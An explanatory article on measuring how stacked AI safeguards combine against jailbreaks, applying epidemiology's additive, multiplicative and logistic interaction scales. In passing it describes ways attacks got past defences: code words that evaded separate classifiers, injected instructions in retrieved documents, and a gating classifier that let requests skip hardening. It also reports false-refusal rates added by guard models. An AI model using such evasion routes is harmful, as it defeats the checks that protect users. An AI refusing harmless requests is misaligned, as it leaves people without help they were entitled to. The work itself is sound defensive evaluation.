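# How Layered AI Safeguards Combine: Additive and Multiplicative Effects on the Probability and Logistic Scales

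## Layered safeguards and the four measurements needed to compare them

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, usually use several safeguards to prevent harmful use. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen what users type and check what the model writes. Each safeguard is a layer, and the layers that protect one model or agent form a stack. Security engineers call this layered approach defence in depth.

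Testing two safeguards separately does not show how well they work together. Suppose one layer alone halves the number of successful attacks on a model, and another alone cuts it by three quarters. Multiplying the remaining shares, one half and one quarter, predicts that an eighth of those attacks will still succeed against both layers. Adding the two reductions gives 125%, which is impossible. If the first layer catches only attacks that the second would also catch, a quarter will still succeed, the same as with the second layer alone. Epidemiologists faced this problem decades ago when they studied how smoking and asbestos together affect the risk of lung cancer, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI safeguards.

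### The layers and their order

The common layers differ in what they check. A rule filter compares a request's text with fixed patterns, such as banned terms or strings from known attacks, and ignores its meaning. An input classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller than the main model, that scores a request for likely harm before the main model receives it. In refusal training, the developer uses examples and feedback to adjust the main model's weights until it declines dangerous requests without any outside check. An output classifier checks the main model's answer and can withhold it from the user.

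A request generally goes through the rules, the input classifier, the model, and the output classifier, in that order. Any of them can end the exchange, so a harmful request succeeds only if all of them let it through.

Real stacks can combine safeguards that work in different ways. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The defences include filters that check only the surface of the text, a guard model (a classifier), a probe that reads the main model's internal activations, and a prompt that primes the model to refuse. The priming prompt doesn't block anything itself. It only makes the model more likely to refuse, so its effect depends on how the model responds to it.

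*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a simpler stack for models whose weights anyone can download. The stack adds a hardening instruction to every request. After the model answers, the same model is prompted in a fresh context to review the answer for harm, and a refusal replaces any answer that fails the review.

To avoid hardening harmless prompts, an earlier version of that defence used a classifier as a gate and hardened only the prompts that the gate flagged. The gate classified 116 of the 300 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, as safe, and the model received those with no defence. An attack got past the defence if either the gate or the hardening missed it, so adding the gate made the defence weaker. Multiplying the miss rates would have predicted a stronger defence, but that calculation applies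 only when every layer examines every request that reaches it, regardless of the other layers' results.

Designers also choose where one layer ends and the next begins. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first ran separate classifiers on inputs and outputs. Attackers got round them by having the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked harmless on its own. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's paper, reports that it replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Successful jailbreaks by human testers fell by more than half even though the system had one fewer layer, while computing costs rose by 50%.

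### Why developers stack them

No single layer is reliable against a determined attacker. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), Anthropic explained that each mechanism protecting its Claude Fable 5 model "alone does not provide perfect defense", but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes a similar approach by OpenAI for a model with advanced hacking abilities, combining trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection and disruption of abuse. The offline work happens after an answer has gone out, so a test that scores single requests will not measure its benefit.

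These two companies are typical. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes complementary layers as normal practice among developers. A key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists defence in depth, which developers use to limit the effect of individual failures, among its main findings.

People who argue for stacking safeguards usually multiply together the shares of attacks that each layer misses. If the layers fail independently, the product is the share that gets past all of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example with invented rates for direct prompt injection, a request that tries to override the system's instructions. The model refuses 60% of these attacks, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. The share that gets through is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5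 = 0.06, or 6%, compared with 40% for the model alone.

The product of the layers' failure probabilities shrinks fast as layers are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an illustration with a joint failure probability of one in ten billion, which ten layers would reach if each failed independently one time in ten. Confirming a rate that low by direct testing would take tens of billions of attempts. The figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that layers fail independently, which is false when they share a blind spot.

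Even if layers fail independently, a layer helps only against attacks that appear in the content it checks. Darapaneni and colleagues run the same calculation for an indirect injection, where the hostile instruction is in a document that the system retrieves. The input classifier checks the user's request but not the document, so adding it lowers the share of attacks that get through only from 80% to 76%. The output filter lowers the share to 42%. A further design, which confines untrusted documents to a second model without permissions, lowers it to 4.2%. The calculation uses declared parameters and doesn't measure how any product performs, but it shows that a claim such as "this layer halves successful attacks" is incomplete unless it specifies which attacks.

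### Attack success rate and the four-cell table

The attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that succeed. To measure it, a tester needs a set of attempts and a judge that decides which succeeded. The judge should be separate from the stack. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* never uses the same model to review answers as part of the defence and to score the attacks. If one model did both jobs, it would also count every harmful answer it wrongly passed as a failed attack, making the defence look better than it was.

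A refusal rate is narrower than an attack success rate because it covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show the attack success rate of either stack, because a classifier may stop a request that the model would have answered, and an answer may still be useless to the attacker.

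For two layers the tester needs four success rates. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, use a notation in which two digits mark the absence (0) or presence (1) of each factor. Applied to safeguards, p00 is the attack success rate with neither layer, p10 the rate with the first only, p01 the rate with the second only, and p11 the rate with both. If 40% of attacks succeed against the undefended model, the question at the start of this section fills three of the cells:

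| | Second layer absent | Second layer present |
|---|---|---|
| First layer absent | p00 = 40% | p01 = 10% |
| First layer present | p10 = 20% | p11 = ? |

The result for both layers together can be estimated from the other three cells, but only a test can measure it. All four cells have to use the same attacks, number of tries and judge. Otherwise, a difference between two cells may come from the testing rather than the layers. The number of combinations to test doubles with each added layer, so three layers have eight and four have sixteen.

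Published results often fill only part of the table. Anthropic reported that its first classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The company calls the 86% model "unguarded", but that model already had its built-in safety training. If refusal training is the first layer and the classifiers are the second, the two figures are p10 and p11. They show that the classifiers greatly reduced the success of those attacks on a model that had refusal training. We would need the two missing cells, p00 and p01, to tell how much the training contributed and whether the classifiers would have done as well without it. Both have to be measured on a version of the model without refusal training, which outsiders cannot make unless they have the weights.

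The same table can be used for false refusals, which are harmless requests that the stack blocks or the model declines. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* counts both cases alike because the user gets no answer either way. On 100 harmless prompts, the false refusal rate was 8% with either of the two surface filters, 26% with the guard model and 39% with the priming prompt. The model refused 8% of the prompts with no safeguard around it, and the filters blocked none. The filters therefore added nothing to the rate, while the guard model added 18 percentage points and the priming prompt added 31. The baseline cell is needed to separate the model's own refusals from those the safeguards add.

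### Measuring the effect of one layer

Two of the four rates are enough to describe one layer's effect, and several measures can be calculated from them. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) set out the standard measures for medical trials in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*. The table applies them to a layer that lowers the attack success rate from 50% to 20%.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
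|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk reduction | rate without the layer minus rate with it | 30 percentage points |
| Relative risk | rate with the layer divided by rate without it | 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Odds | p / (1 − p) | 1 without the layer, 0.25 with it |
| Odds ratio | odds with the layer divided by odds without it | 0.25 / 1 = 0.25 |
| Log-odds | natural logarithm of the odds | 0 without the layer, −1.39 with it |
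| Log odds ratio | log-odds with the layer minus log-odds without it | −1.39 |

The absolute risk reduction is the share of all attempts that used to succeed but now fail, here 30 out of every 100. The relative risk is the share of former successes that remain, here 40%, so the layer has removed 60% of them.

The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, rather than by all attempts. At a success rate of 50%, the odds are 1. At 20%, there is one success for every four failures, so the odds are 0.25. A layer that lowers the success rate from 50% to 20% therefore has an odds ratio of 0.25, but it reduces successful attacks by 60%, not by three quarters. Higgins and colleagues warn that readers often misread an odds ratio as a relative risk, which exaggerates the effect of an intervention, especially when the event is common. The mistake hardly matters for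 rare events. A layer that lowers the success rate from 1% to 0.4% has a relative risk of 0.40 and an odds ratio of about 0.398.

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns ratios into differences. Halving the odds changes the log-odds by −0.69 and doubling them changes it by +0.69, so opposite effects of equal strength are equally far from zero. Statisticians call the scale of log-odds the logistic scale. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a sum of effects on this scale always converts back into a success rate between 0 and 1.

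### What "interaction" means

With all four cells filled, a tester can check whether two layers combine as expected. Statisticians call a departure from expectation an interaction. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) defines it as a failure of separate effects to combine additively. For outcomes with two possible values, the paper applies this definition to a chosen function of the probability. That function determines the scale, so a claim of interaction is incomplete without a stated scale.

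On the probability scale, the measure that VanderWeele and Knol give is

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00,

which equals zero when the two absolute risk reductions sum to the joint reduction. This is additive combination. On the log scale, effects add when relative risks multiply, and the corresponding measure is

(p11 × p00) / (p10 × p01),

which equals 1 under multiplicative combination. The logistic scale has the same kind of measure with odds in place of probabilities.

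VanderWeele and Knol write about exposures that raise the risk of disease, so in their work a positive value on the probability scale means that two exposures together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Safeguards lower risk, so a positive value means that the pair prevents fewer attacks than the sum of the separate reductions.

In the example with the 40% baseline, the separate reductions of 20 and 30 percentage points sum to 50, which exceeds the baseline. The interaction on the probability scale is therefore at least 10 points, whatever the result of the joint test. Suppose the layers are two filters on separate machines that never exchange a signal, and that they miss attacks independently. Then p11 is 5%, the measure on the probability scale is 15 points, and the measure on the log scale is exactly 1, which means no interaction. The 15 points result from the choice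 of scale and from reductions that are large relative to the baseline, not from interference between the filters. Berrington de González and Cox call the terminology "in some ways unfortunate" because "interaction" does not necessarily imply synergy or antagonism in the underlying process.

A tester also can't infer from additive rates that the layers work independently. Some layers physically affect each other, as the gate did when it switched the hardening off and as a priming prompt does when it changes what the model will refuse, but their four rates could still happen to add up on one scale or another. To learn whether one layer changes how another works, a tester has to look at what each layer received and what it did with it, case by case.

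## One set of results read on three scales

A tester who knows three of the four cells can predict the fourth, but only after deciding what "no interaction" means. The definition depends on the scale, and when both layers work well, the predictions differ greatly. The same measured result can then be better than expected on one scale and worse than expected on another.

### The three predictions

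On the probability scale, the tester subtracts both layers' absolute risk reductions from the baseline rate, p00. The reduction is p00 − p10 for the first layer and p00 − p01 for the second, so the result is p10 + p01 − p00.

On the log scale, the tester multiplies the baseline rate by both relative risks, p10/p00 and p01/p00. The result is p10 × p01 / p00.

The logistic scale requires one more step because it uses odds. The tester multiplies the baseline odds by both odds ratios, then converts the resulting odds to a rate by dividing them by one plus those odds. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives this conversion for a single odds ratio, which a doctor might apply to a patient's estimated risk without treatment.

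In *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, Walter and Belo (2023) use all three rules to plan trials in which patients receive one treatment, the other, both or neither. They assume that each treatment lowers the rate of an event such as death, so their problem closely resembles combining two safeguards. The number of patients a trial needs depends partly on the event rate in the group that gets both treatments, and the planner's guess at that rate depends on the scale.

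### A worked example

Suppose 80% of a set of attacks succeed against the undefended model, 40% with only the first layer and 20% with only the second. The odds of success are then 4, 0.667 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is 1/6 for the first layer and 1/16 for the second.

| Scale | Calculation | Predicted p11 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 + 0.20 − 0.80 | −20% |
| Log | 0.40 × 0.20 / 0.80 | 10% |
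| Logistic | odds of 4 × 1/6 × 1/16 = 1/24, or 1 success in 25 attempts | 4% |

Suppose the tester turns both layers on and 6% of the attacks succeed. On the log scale, the pair does better than the multiplicative rule predicts, because 6% is 0.6 times the predicted rate. On the logistic scale, it does worse than predicted, because the odds at 6% are 0.064, which is 1.53 times the predicted 1/24. On the probability scale, the separate reductions of 40 and 60 points sum to 100, but the joint reduction is only 74 points, 26 short of the additive prediction.

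All three comparisons describe the same four rates correctly. A developer who wanted to present the layers as reinforcing each other could quote the first, and a critic could quote either of the others. Any joint rate between 4% and 10% would split the log and logistic scales in this way. (The example treats the rates as exact. A test on only a hundred attacks could not reliably tell 6% from 4% or 10%.)

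### When additivity is impossible

The prediction of −20% has nothing to do with the high baseline. These layers have the same relative reductions as the pair that opened the previous section, 50% and 75%, which sum to more than 100%. If r1 and r2 are the two relative reductions, the additive prediction is

p00 × (1 − r1 − r2),

which is negative whenever r1 and r2 sum to more than 1, whatever the baseline. Two layers that each stop more than half of the successful attacks can therefore never combine additively. Walter and Belo run into the same limit in trial planning, and they restrict the size of the additive effects to avoid event rates below 0 or above 1.

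One strong layer is enough to push the additive prediction below zero. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacks by an adversary writing fluent prompts succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard, 3% with the guard model alone and 65% with a perturbation aggregator alone. The guard model removed 96% of the successes and the aggregator removed 12%. These sum to 108%, so the additive prediction for the pair is a success rate of −6%. Any layer that removes more than about 4% of successes by itself will fall short of additivity when paired with that guard model, however well it works, because the success rate cannot go below zero.

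The log and logistic rules predict 2.6% and 2.0% for the same pair. Each cell in that experiment had 300 attempts, so the two predictions differ by about two successful attacks. The predictions are much closer than in the worked example because the aggregator has so little effect.

### What changes when successes are rare

Dividing every rate in the worked example by 100 keeps the relative risks the same but changes the result on the logistic scale.

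| | 80%, 40%, 20%, measured 6% | 0.8%, 0.4%, 0.2%, measured 0.06% |
|---|---|---|
| Additive prediction | −20% | −0.2% |
| Log prediction | 10% | 0.1% |
| Logistic prediction | 4% | 0.0997% |
| Measured rate / log prediction | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Measured odds / odds predicted on the logistic scale | 1.53 | 0.60 |
| Shortfall from additivity | 26 points | 0.26 points |

At the lower rates, the log and logistic predictions are almost identical, and the pair does better than both. Additivity remains impossible.

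The two scales converge because odds are p/(1 − p), and 1 − p is close to 1 when p is small. The exact relation follows from an identity in Shannin and Brumback (2021), *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, which splits an odds ratio into a relative risk for the outcome and another for its opposite. For the four-cell table, the logistic measure of interaction is the log measure multiplied by

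(1 − p10)(1 − p01) / ((1 − p11)(1 − p00)).

At the high rates, this factor is 0.48/0.188, or 2.55, and multiplying 0.6 by it gives 1.53. At the low rates, the factor is 1.003 and has almost no effect.

Epidemiologists can often ignore the difference between relative risks and odds ratios because the outcomes they study are rare. VanderWeele and Knol work through data on lung cancer in which the risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos and 4.5% for people exposed to both. The measure of interaction was 0.78 with relative risks and 0.80 with odds ratios. They mention 10% as a common threshold for a rare outcome, and the outcome has to be rare in all four combinations of the two exposures.

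Red-team tests, in which people or programs attack a model on purpose, usually don't meet that condition. Testers choose attacks that work, so the baseline, which is one of the four cells, is high. Even if the joint rate is only 1%, a p00 of 74% leaves 1 − p00, or 0.26, in the denominator of the factor above. The guard model in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* had a relative risk of 0.041 and an odds ratio of 0.011, almost a fourfold difference.

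The choice of attacks can also change the result on the logistic scale, even if the layers stay the same. Suppose a tester has 100 attacks that produce the high rates in the table and adds 9,900 prompts that never succeed against any version of the model. Every rate falls by a factor of 100. The layers still stop the same attacks, and the log measure stays at 0.6, but the logistic measure falls from 1.53 to 0.60. A tester comparing logistic interactions from two red-team sets therefore needs to know how many attempts in each could have worked.

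### Two effective layers always interact on some scale

The log prediction minus the additive prediction equals

(p00 − p10)(p00 − p01) / p00,

the product of the two absolute risk reductions divided by the baseline. In the worked example this is 0.40 × 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.30, the distance from −20% to 10%. It can be zero only if one of the layers has no effect.

So if both layers have an effect, they must interact on the log scale when they combine additively and on the probability scale when they combine multiplicatively. VanderWeele and Knol state this result for exposures in general and illustrate it with small tables. If the rate is 2% with neither exposure, 7% with one alone, 5% with the other alone and 10% with both, the effects are additive, but the joint relative risk is 0.57 times the product of the separate ones. If the 7% becomes 4%, the relative risks multiply exactly, and the joint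 rate is 3 points above the additive prediction. They conclude that finding an interaction on some unspecified scale is "relatively uninteresting", since it means only that both factors have an effect.

When both layers lower the attack success rate, the multiplicative (log-scale) prediction is always higher than the additive one. Any result between them is better than multiplicative and worse than additive. Pairs of good safeguards often produce such results, because their additive prediction is often below zero.

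The result doesn't hold for odds ratios. Suppose the four rates are 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. The separate reductions of 20 and 40 points sum to the joint reduction of 60, so the layers are additive. The odds are 4, 1.5, 0.667 and 0.25, and 1.5 × 0.667 / 4 is 0.25, so there is no interaction on the logistic scale either, because the rates are symmetrical around 50%. This can happen in a red-team test but not with rare diseases. On the log scale, the predicted rate for the pair is 30%, so the actual rate of 20% is better than predicted.

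### Interactions that rescaling can remove

A change of scale can make some interactions disappear, but not all. Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable, or quantitative, if some transformation of the outcome makes the separate effects additive. If no transformation does so, the interaction is non-removable, or qualitative, typically because a factor that helps in one setting does harm in another.

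The interaction in the worked example is removable because each layer lowers the attack success rate whether or not the other is present. The first layer lowers the rate from 80% to 40% on its own and from 20% to 6% when the second is also present. A statistician could construct a scale that stretches the lower range until those two drops are the same size, and the layers would not interact on that scale.

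Berrington de González and Cox warn against making effects additive by measuring them on a scale that is hard to interpret. Their example is a cube root, which might remove an interaction but would make little sense as a measure unless the original quantity was a volume. A scale built to fit one table of safeguard results would lack the practical interpretation that the probability, log and logistic scales all have.

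If 25% of attacks had succeeded against both layers together, no change of scale would remove the interaction between them. The first layer would halve the success rate when used alone but raise it from 20% to 25% when added to the second. A scale that keeps higher rates above lower ones can change the size of that rise but can't turn it into a fall.

Berrington de González and Cox give a medical case of this kind from the Million Women Study, a large British cohort. Among women of normal weight, users of a certain type of hormone replacement therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer that non-users had. Among obese women, users had 0.67 times the risk that non-users had, so an average of the two ratios would not describe either group.

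The gate from the previous section doesn't change the attack success rate by itself, but adding it when hardening is in place lets more attacks through. No transformation can make two equal rates unequal, so this interaction is non-removable too.

To find a reversal, a tester has to compare p11 with p10 and p01. Comparing each cell only with p00 can miss one, because a p11 of 25% still looks like a large improvement on a p00 of 80%. Berrington de González and Cox describe reversals as relatively rare and warn that analysts who count only reversals as interactions would miss important quantitative interactions. A second layer that stops three quarters of attacks alone but only a tenth when used with the first adds little protection, even though rescaling could make the two layers' effects look additive.

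### Asbestos and smoking

The best-known example of this dispute over scales comes from lung cancer. *Low-Dose Exposure to Asbestos and Lung Cancer* (Gustavsson, Nyberg and colleagues, 2002) compared 1,038 men in Stockholm County who had the disease with 2,359 men selected at random from the same population. Berrington de González and Cox use the study's relative risks, which are set to 1 for men who did not smoke at the time and had never worked with asbestos.

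| | No asbestos | Asbestos (2.5 fiber-years or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Not a current smoker | 1.0 | 10.2 |
| Current smoker | 21.7 | 43.1 |

A fiber-year measures cumulative exposure by combining the concentration of fibers in the air with the years spent breathing it. If the effects were additive, men with both exposures would have a relative risk of 21.7 + 10.2 − 1 = 30.9. If they were multiplicative, it would be 21.7 × 10.2, or about 221.3. The observed 43.1 was significantly below the multiplicative figure and somewhat above the additive one, though the difference from the additive figure was not large enough to rule out chance. Gustavsson and colleagues estimated the joint effect at 1.15 times the additive prediction and 0.31 times the multiplicative one. These are summary estimates, not simple ratios of the figures in this table.

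Berrington de González and Cox accept that these data can be read as independent action on an additive scale or as negative interaction on a multiplicative one. Choosing between the readings would take biological or other outside information, which researchers rarely have. The additive reading was enough for policy. Smoking added about the same absolute risk for men with and without asbestos exposure, so the data gave no special reason to target asbestos workers for help with quitting smoking.

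The same figures look much more like the safeguard example if one starts with the men who had both exposures and treats the absence of each exposure as a layer of protection. The baseline is then 43.1. Without smoking it is 10.2, without asbestos 21.7, and without either 1.0. The multiplicative prediction for removing both is 10.2 × 21.7 / 43.1, or about 5.1, and the actual figure is a fifth of that. The additive prediction is −11.2, which is impossible. So a pair of exposures that does less harm together than the multiplicative rule predicts is, seen from the other end, a pair of protections that does more good than the rule predicts. (This is arithmetic on groups of men who differed in exposure. The study did not follow anyone who gave up smoking or left an asbestos job.)

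Other studies support the multiplicative reading. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* describes a 1979 cohort of US insulation workers in which smoking raised the risk about 10-fold, asbestos about 5-fold and the two together about 50-fold. An additive combination would have raised it about 15-fold. *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes* (Olsson, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2017) pooled 14 studies, including the Stockholm one, with 16,901 cases in total. Among men, the joint effect was more than additive and not detectably different from multiplicative.

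The Stockholm result illustrates well how scales work, but it is weak evidence for a general claim about asbestos. The interval for the relative risk from asbestos alone ran from 2.5 to 41.2, so the multiplicative prediction based on that relative risk was very uncertain. Safeguard tests can have the same problem when one of the four cells contains few successful attacks.

### Counting successes or counting blocks

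Developers sometimes report the share of attacks that succeed and sometimes the share that a stack blocks. On the log scale, it matters which share a tester uses, even though the two sum to 100%.

In the worked example, the undefended model resists 20% of attacks. It resists 60% with the first layer alone and 80% with the second alone, which are three and four times the baseline. Multiplying these ratios predicts that both layers together will resist twelve times the baseline, or 240% of attacks, which is impossible even for a pair that stops every attack. The measured 94% is 0.39 times that prediction. The pair therefore does worse than multiplicative for blocked attacks, although the same test showed it doing better than multiplicative for successful attacks.

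*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) calls the ratio with the outcome labels swapped the "survival ratio." The name fits medicine, where the opposite outcome is often survival, but the ratio applies to any outcome, including a blocked attack.

The logistic scale doesn't have this problem, because the odds of blocking an attack are the reciprocal of the odds that it succeeds. The logistic rule predicts 24 blocked attacks for every successful one, and the test measured 15.7. The measured odds are 0.65 times the prediction, or 1/1.53, so the pair falls short by the same factor whether we count blocked or successful attacks. The probability scale is symmetric too, since a 74-point fall in the success rate is a 74-point rise in the block rate.

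Shannin and Brumback show the same conflict with an exposure that raises a risk from 70% to 90% in men and from 20% to 30% in women. The relative risk is larger for women, at 1.50 against 1.29. But the exposure cuts men's chance of avoiding harm to a third of its former value and women's only to seven eighths, so by that measure men seem worse affected. When they drew all four rates at random between 0 and 1, the group that seemed worse affected depended on which outcome was measured in one case out of six. Real safeguard results are not random draws, so that figure shows only that the conflict can occur without unusual rates.

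The problem also affects false refusals, because layers raise that rate. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports false refusal rates of 8% without safeguards, 26% with the guard model and 39% with the priming prompt. The multiplicative rule predicts a refusal rate of 127% for the two together when applied to refusals. When applied to answered prompts, it predicts that 49% would still get an answer, so 51% would be refused. The additive rule predicts a refusal rate of 57%, and the logistic rule predicts 72%.

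Mindel Sheps proposed a way around this in 1958. When an intervention lowers a risk, her rule compares the proportions of people who have the bad outcome, as a ratio. When it raises a risk, the rule uses the ratio of the proportions who escape that outcome. Huitfeldt and colleagues defend a version of this rule on causal grounds. Applied to a stack of safeguards, it would mean multiplying attack success rates for attacks and the shares of prompts answered for harmless prompts. Both products stay between 0 and 1, though that alone doesn't settle which scale a developer should prefer.

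Shannin and Brumback also prove that if the relative risks for an outcome and for its opposite show a difference in the same direction, the risk difference and the odds ratio show it in that direction too. A tester can therefore calculate the multiplicative measure for both successes and blocks. If the pair of safeguards falls short on both, it falls short on all the scales discussed here.

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, adding a second input defence seems to help less than expected on all three scales. Spotlighting, which marks off untrusted text, and the self-reminder, which prompts the model to answer responsibly, each roughly halved successful attacks. On Qwen, one of the two models tested, 20.3% of attacks succeeded with spotlighting alone and 18.3% with a second input layer added. If the baseline was near 40% and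 the second layer was about as strong as the self-reminder, the log rule predicts about 10%, the logistic rule about 9% and the additive rule about zero. Counting blocked attacks instead of successful ones leads to the same conclusion.

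## What each rule of combination assumes about overlap between layers

The rates p00, p10 and p01 show how many attacks each layer stops by itself, but not whether the two layers stop the same ones. The additive and multiplicative rules make different assumptions about this overlap. To compare them, we can treat each layer as the set of attacks that succeed against the undefended model but fail once the layer is on.

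### Three patterns of overlap

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 attacks and 800 succeed with neither layer in place. The first layer alone stops 400 of the 800, and the second alone stops 320. The three success rates are then p00 = 80%, p10 = 40% and p01 = 48%.

If no attack is in both sets, the layers together stop 720 attacks, so their absolute risk reductions of 40 and 32 points add up to 72 points.

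If the sets are independent, the second layer would stop 40% of the attacks the first layer stops and 40% of those it misses. It therefore stops 160 of the 400 that get past the first layer. That leaves 800 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 240 attacks, the multiplicative prediction.

If the sets are nested, all 320 attacks that the second layer stops are among the 400 that the first stops, so adding the second layer stops no additional attacks.

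| Pattern | Attacks that either layer would stop alone | Attacks the pair stops | Attacks that get through | p11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | 0 | 720 | 80 | 8% |
| Independent | 160 | 560 | 240 | 24% |
| Nested | 320 | 400 | 400 | 40% |

The same three measured rates are thus compatible with joint rates that differ by a factor of five.

Chester Bliss, an entomologist who studied insecticides, described part of this range in 1939 in *The toxicity of poisons applied jointly*. Vakil and Trappe (2019), in *Drug Combinations*, give his formula. If E1 is the share affected by the stronger agent and E2 the share affected by the weaker, the share affected by both together is

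E1 + E2 × (1 − E1) × (1 − r),

where r is the correlation between susceptibility to one agent and susceptibility to the other. With E1 = 0.5 and E2 = 0.4, an r of 0 gives 0.7, which matches the independent row of the table. An r of 1 gives 0.5, which matches the nested row, and an r of 0.5 gives 0.6, or 320 attacks getting through. Bliss considered values of r only from 0 to 1, so disjoint sets fall outside his range. They are conceivable for safeguards, for instance when a developer builds two filters for entirely different kinds of attack.

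### Why additivity is the best case for layers that only block

Let c be the share of all attempts that either layer would stop by itself. Adding the two absolute risk reductions counts those attempts twice, so the joint reduction is the sum minus c. This gives

p11 = p10 + p01 − p00 + c.

The interaction on the probability scale, p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, is therefore exactly c. In the previous section's worked example, with rates of 80%, 40%, 20% and 6%, the joint reduction was 26 points smaller than the sum of the separate reductions. If those layers only block, then 260 of every 1,000 attacks were ones that either layer could stop on its own.

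Because c cannot be negative, p11 cannot be lower than p10 + p01 − p00. Nor can c exceed either layer's own reduction. Since c is at most p00 − p10, p11 is at most p01, and the same argument with the layers swapped shows that it is at most p10. So

p10 + p01 − p00 ≤ p11 ≤ the smaller of p10 and p01,

with zero as the lower limit whenever the left side is negative. Additivity is the best possible result for such a pair, so falling short of it is normal. In the worked example, the layers stopped 400 and 600 of the same 800 successful attacks, so at least 200 had to be in both sets.

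The bounds still hold when a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, although the proof treats each attack as having a fixed result. If an attack passes one layer with probability s and, independently, the other with probability t, it passes both with probability st. This is at least s + t − 1, because the difference is (1 − s)(1 − t), and at most the smaller of s and t.

### When one layer changes how another works

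The bounds assume that an attack gets past the pair exactly when it would get past each layer alone. This assumption fails when a layer changes the text that another receives or changes what the model generates.

Howard and Webster (2012), in *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology*, list all 16 ways in which an individual's outcome can depend on two exposures. Five of these apply to an attack facing two layers that can only block: the attack always succeeds, it always fails, only the first layer stops it, only the second layer stops it, or either layer would stop it. The table shows three of the other 11, which break the bounds.

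| Neither layer | First only | Second only | Both | Effect on p11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Can push it below the additive prediction |
| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Can push it above p10 |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Can push it above both p10 and p01 |

The gate described earlier produced attacks like those in the middle row when it switched off hardening that would have stopped them. Attacks like those in the top row can occur when two layers both make the model more cautious but neither is enough by itself.

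The effects of different types of attack can also cancel, as Howard and Webster point out for exposures. If 5% of attacks are of a type that either layer would stop and another 5% are of a type that only the pair can stop, the four rates are additive.

Epidemiologists would also call two layers interdependent if either could stop the same attack, since whether one makes a difference depends on whether the other is on. Howard and Webster explain that toxicologists would not find the equivalent result for two poisons biologically informative. The toxicologists' view is more useful for two separate filters, because the overlap shows only redundancy.

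Some layers might help an attacker. The perturbation aggregator in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* makes several altered copies of a prompt, sorts the model's responses into refusals and answers, and returns one from the larger group. If the alterations weaken the model's refusals, most copies get an answer and the aggregator returns one of those answers. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that refuses readily, 53% of one set of 100 prompts succeeded with the aggregator and 42% without it. The difference could be due to chance, and the aggregator reduced success on identical prompts on the paper's main test model, Vicuna-7B. Still, the bounds may not hold for a layer that rewrites prompts. They also don't apply when an attacker writes new prompts for each combination of layers, because the four cells then contain different attacks.

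### The logistic scale and a shared threshold

The logistic rule follows from a different mechanism. Suppose every attack has a certain strength and succeeds if its strength exceeds a threshold. Each layer raises the threshold by a fixed amount. If strengths follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the success rate at threshold t is

1 / (1 + e^t).

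The odds of success are then e^(−t). Raising the threshold by b multiplies the odds by e^(−b), whatever the baseline. Two layers together raise the threshold by b1 + b2, so their odds ratios multiply.

In the example with 1,000 attacks, the threshold starts at −1.39. The first layer raises it by 1.79 and the second by 1.47, which puts it at 1.87 with both on. The predicted success rate is 13.3%, or about 133 attacks. (The logistic distribution is a convenient choice. With normally distributed strengths, the prediction would be 12.6%.)

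Under this mechanism, each layer alone stops the weakest of the 800 successful attacks, so the 320 that the second layer stops are all among the 400 that the first stops. Of the 400 attacks strong enough to get past either layer alone, the pair lets through only 133, because the other 267 cannot get past both increases together. Bliss described the same effect for poisons that act in a similar way, where susceptibility to one is completely correlated with susceptibility to the other, but the mixture is more toxic than independent action would predict.

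Layers that raise a shared threshold can even reduce attack success by more than the additive rule predicts. If attacks succeed 95% of the time with neither layer, 90% with one and 85% with the other, the additive rule predicts 80% with both, but the logistic rule predicts 73%. Two layers that only block attacks could never bring the rate below 80%.

Toxicologists compare such rules using a thought experiment called the sham combination, in which the second drug is really another dose of the first. Suppose one layer lowers attack success from 80% to 40%, and a developer adds the same layer again.

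- A second copy of a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same text stops nothing new, so the rate stays at 40%.
- The multiplicative rule predicts 20%.
- A second equal increase in the threshold gives 10%.

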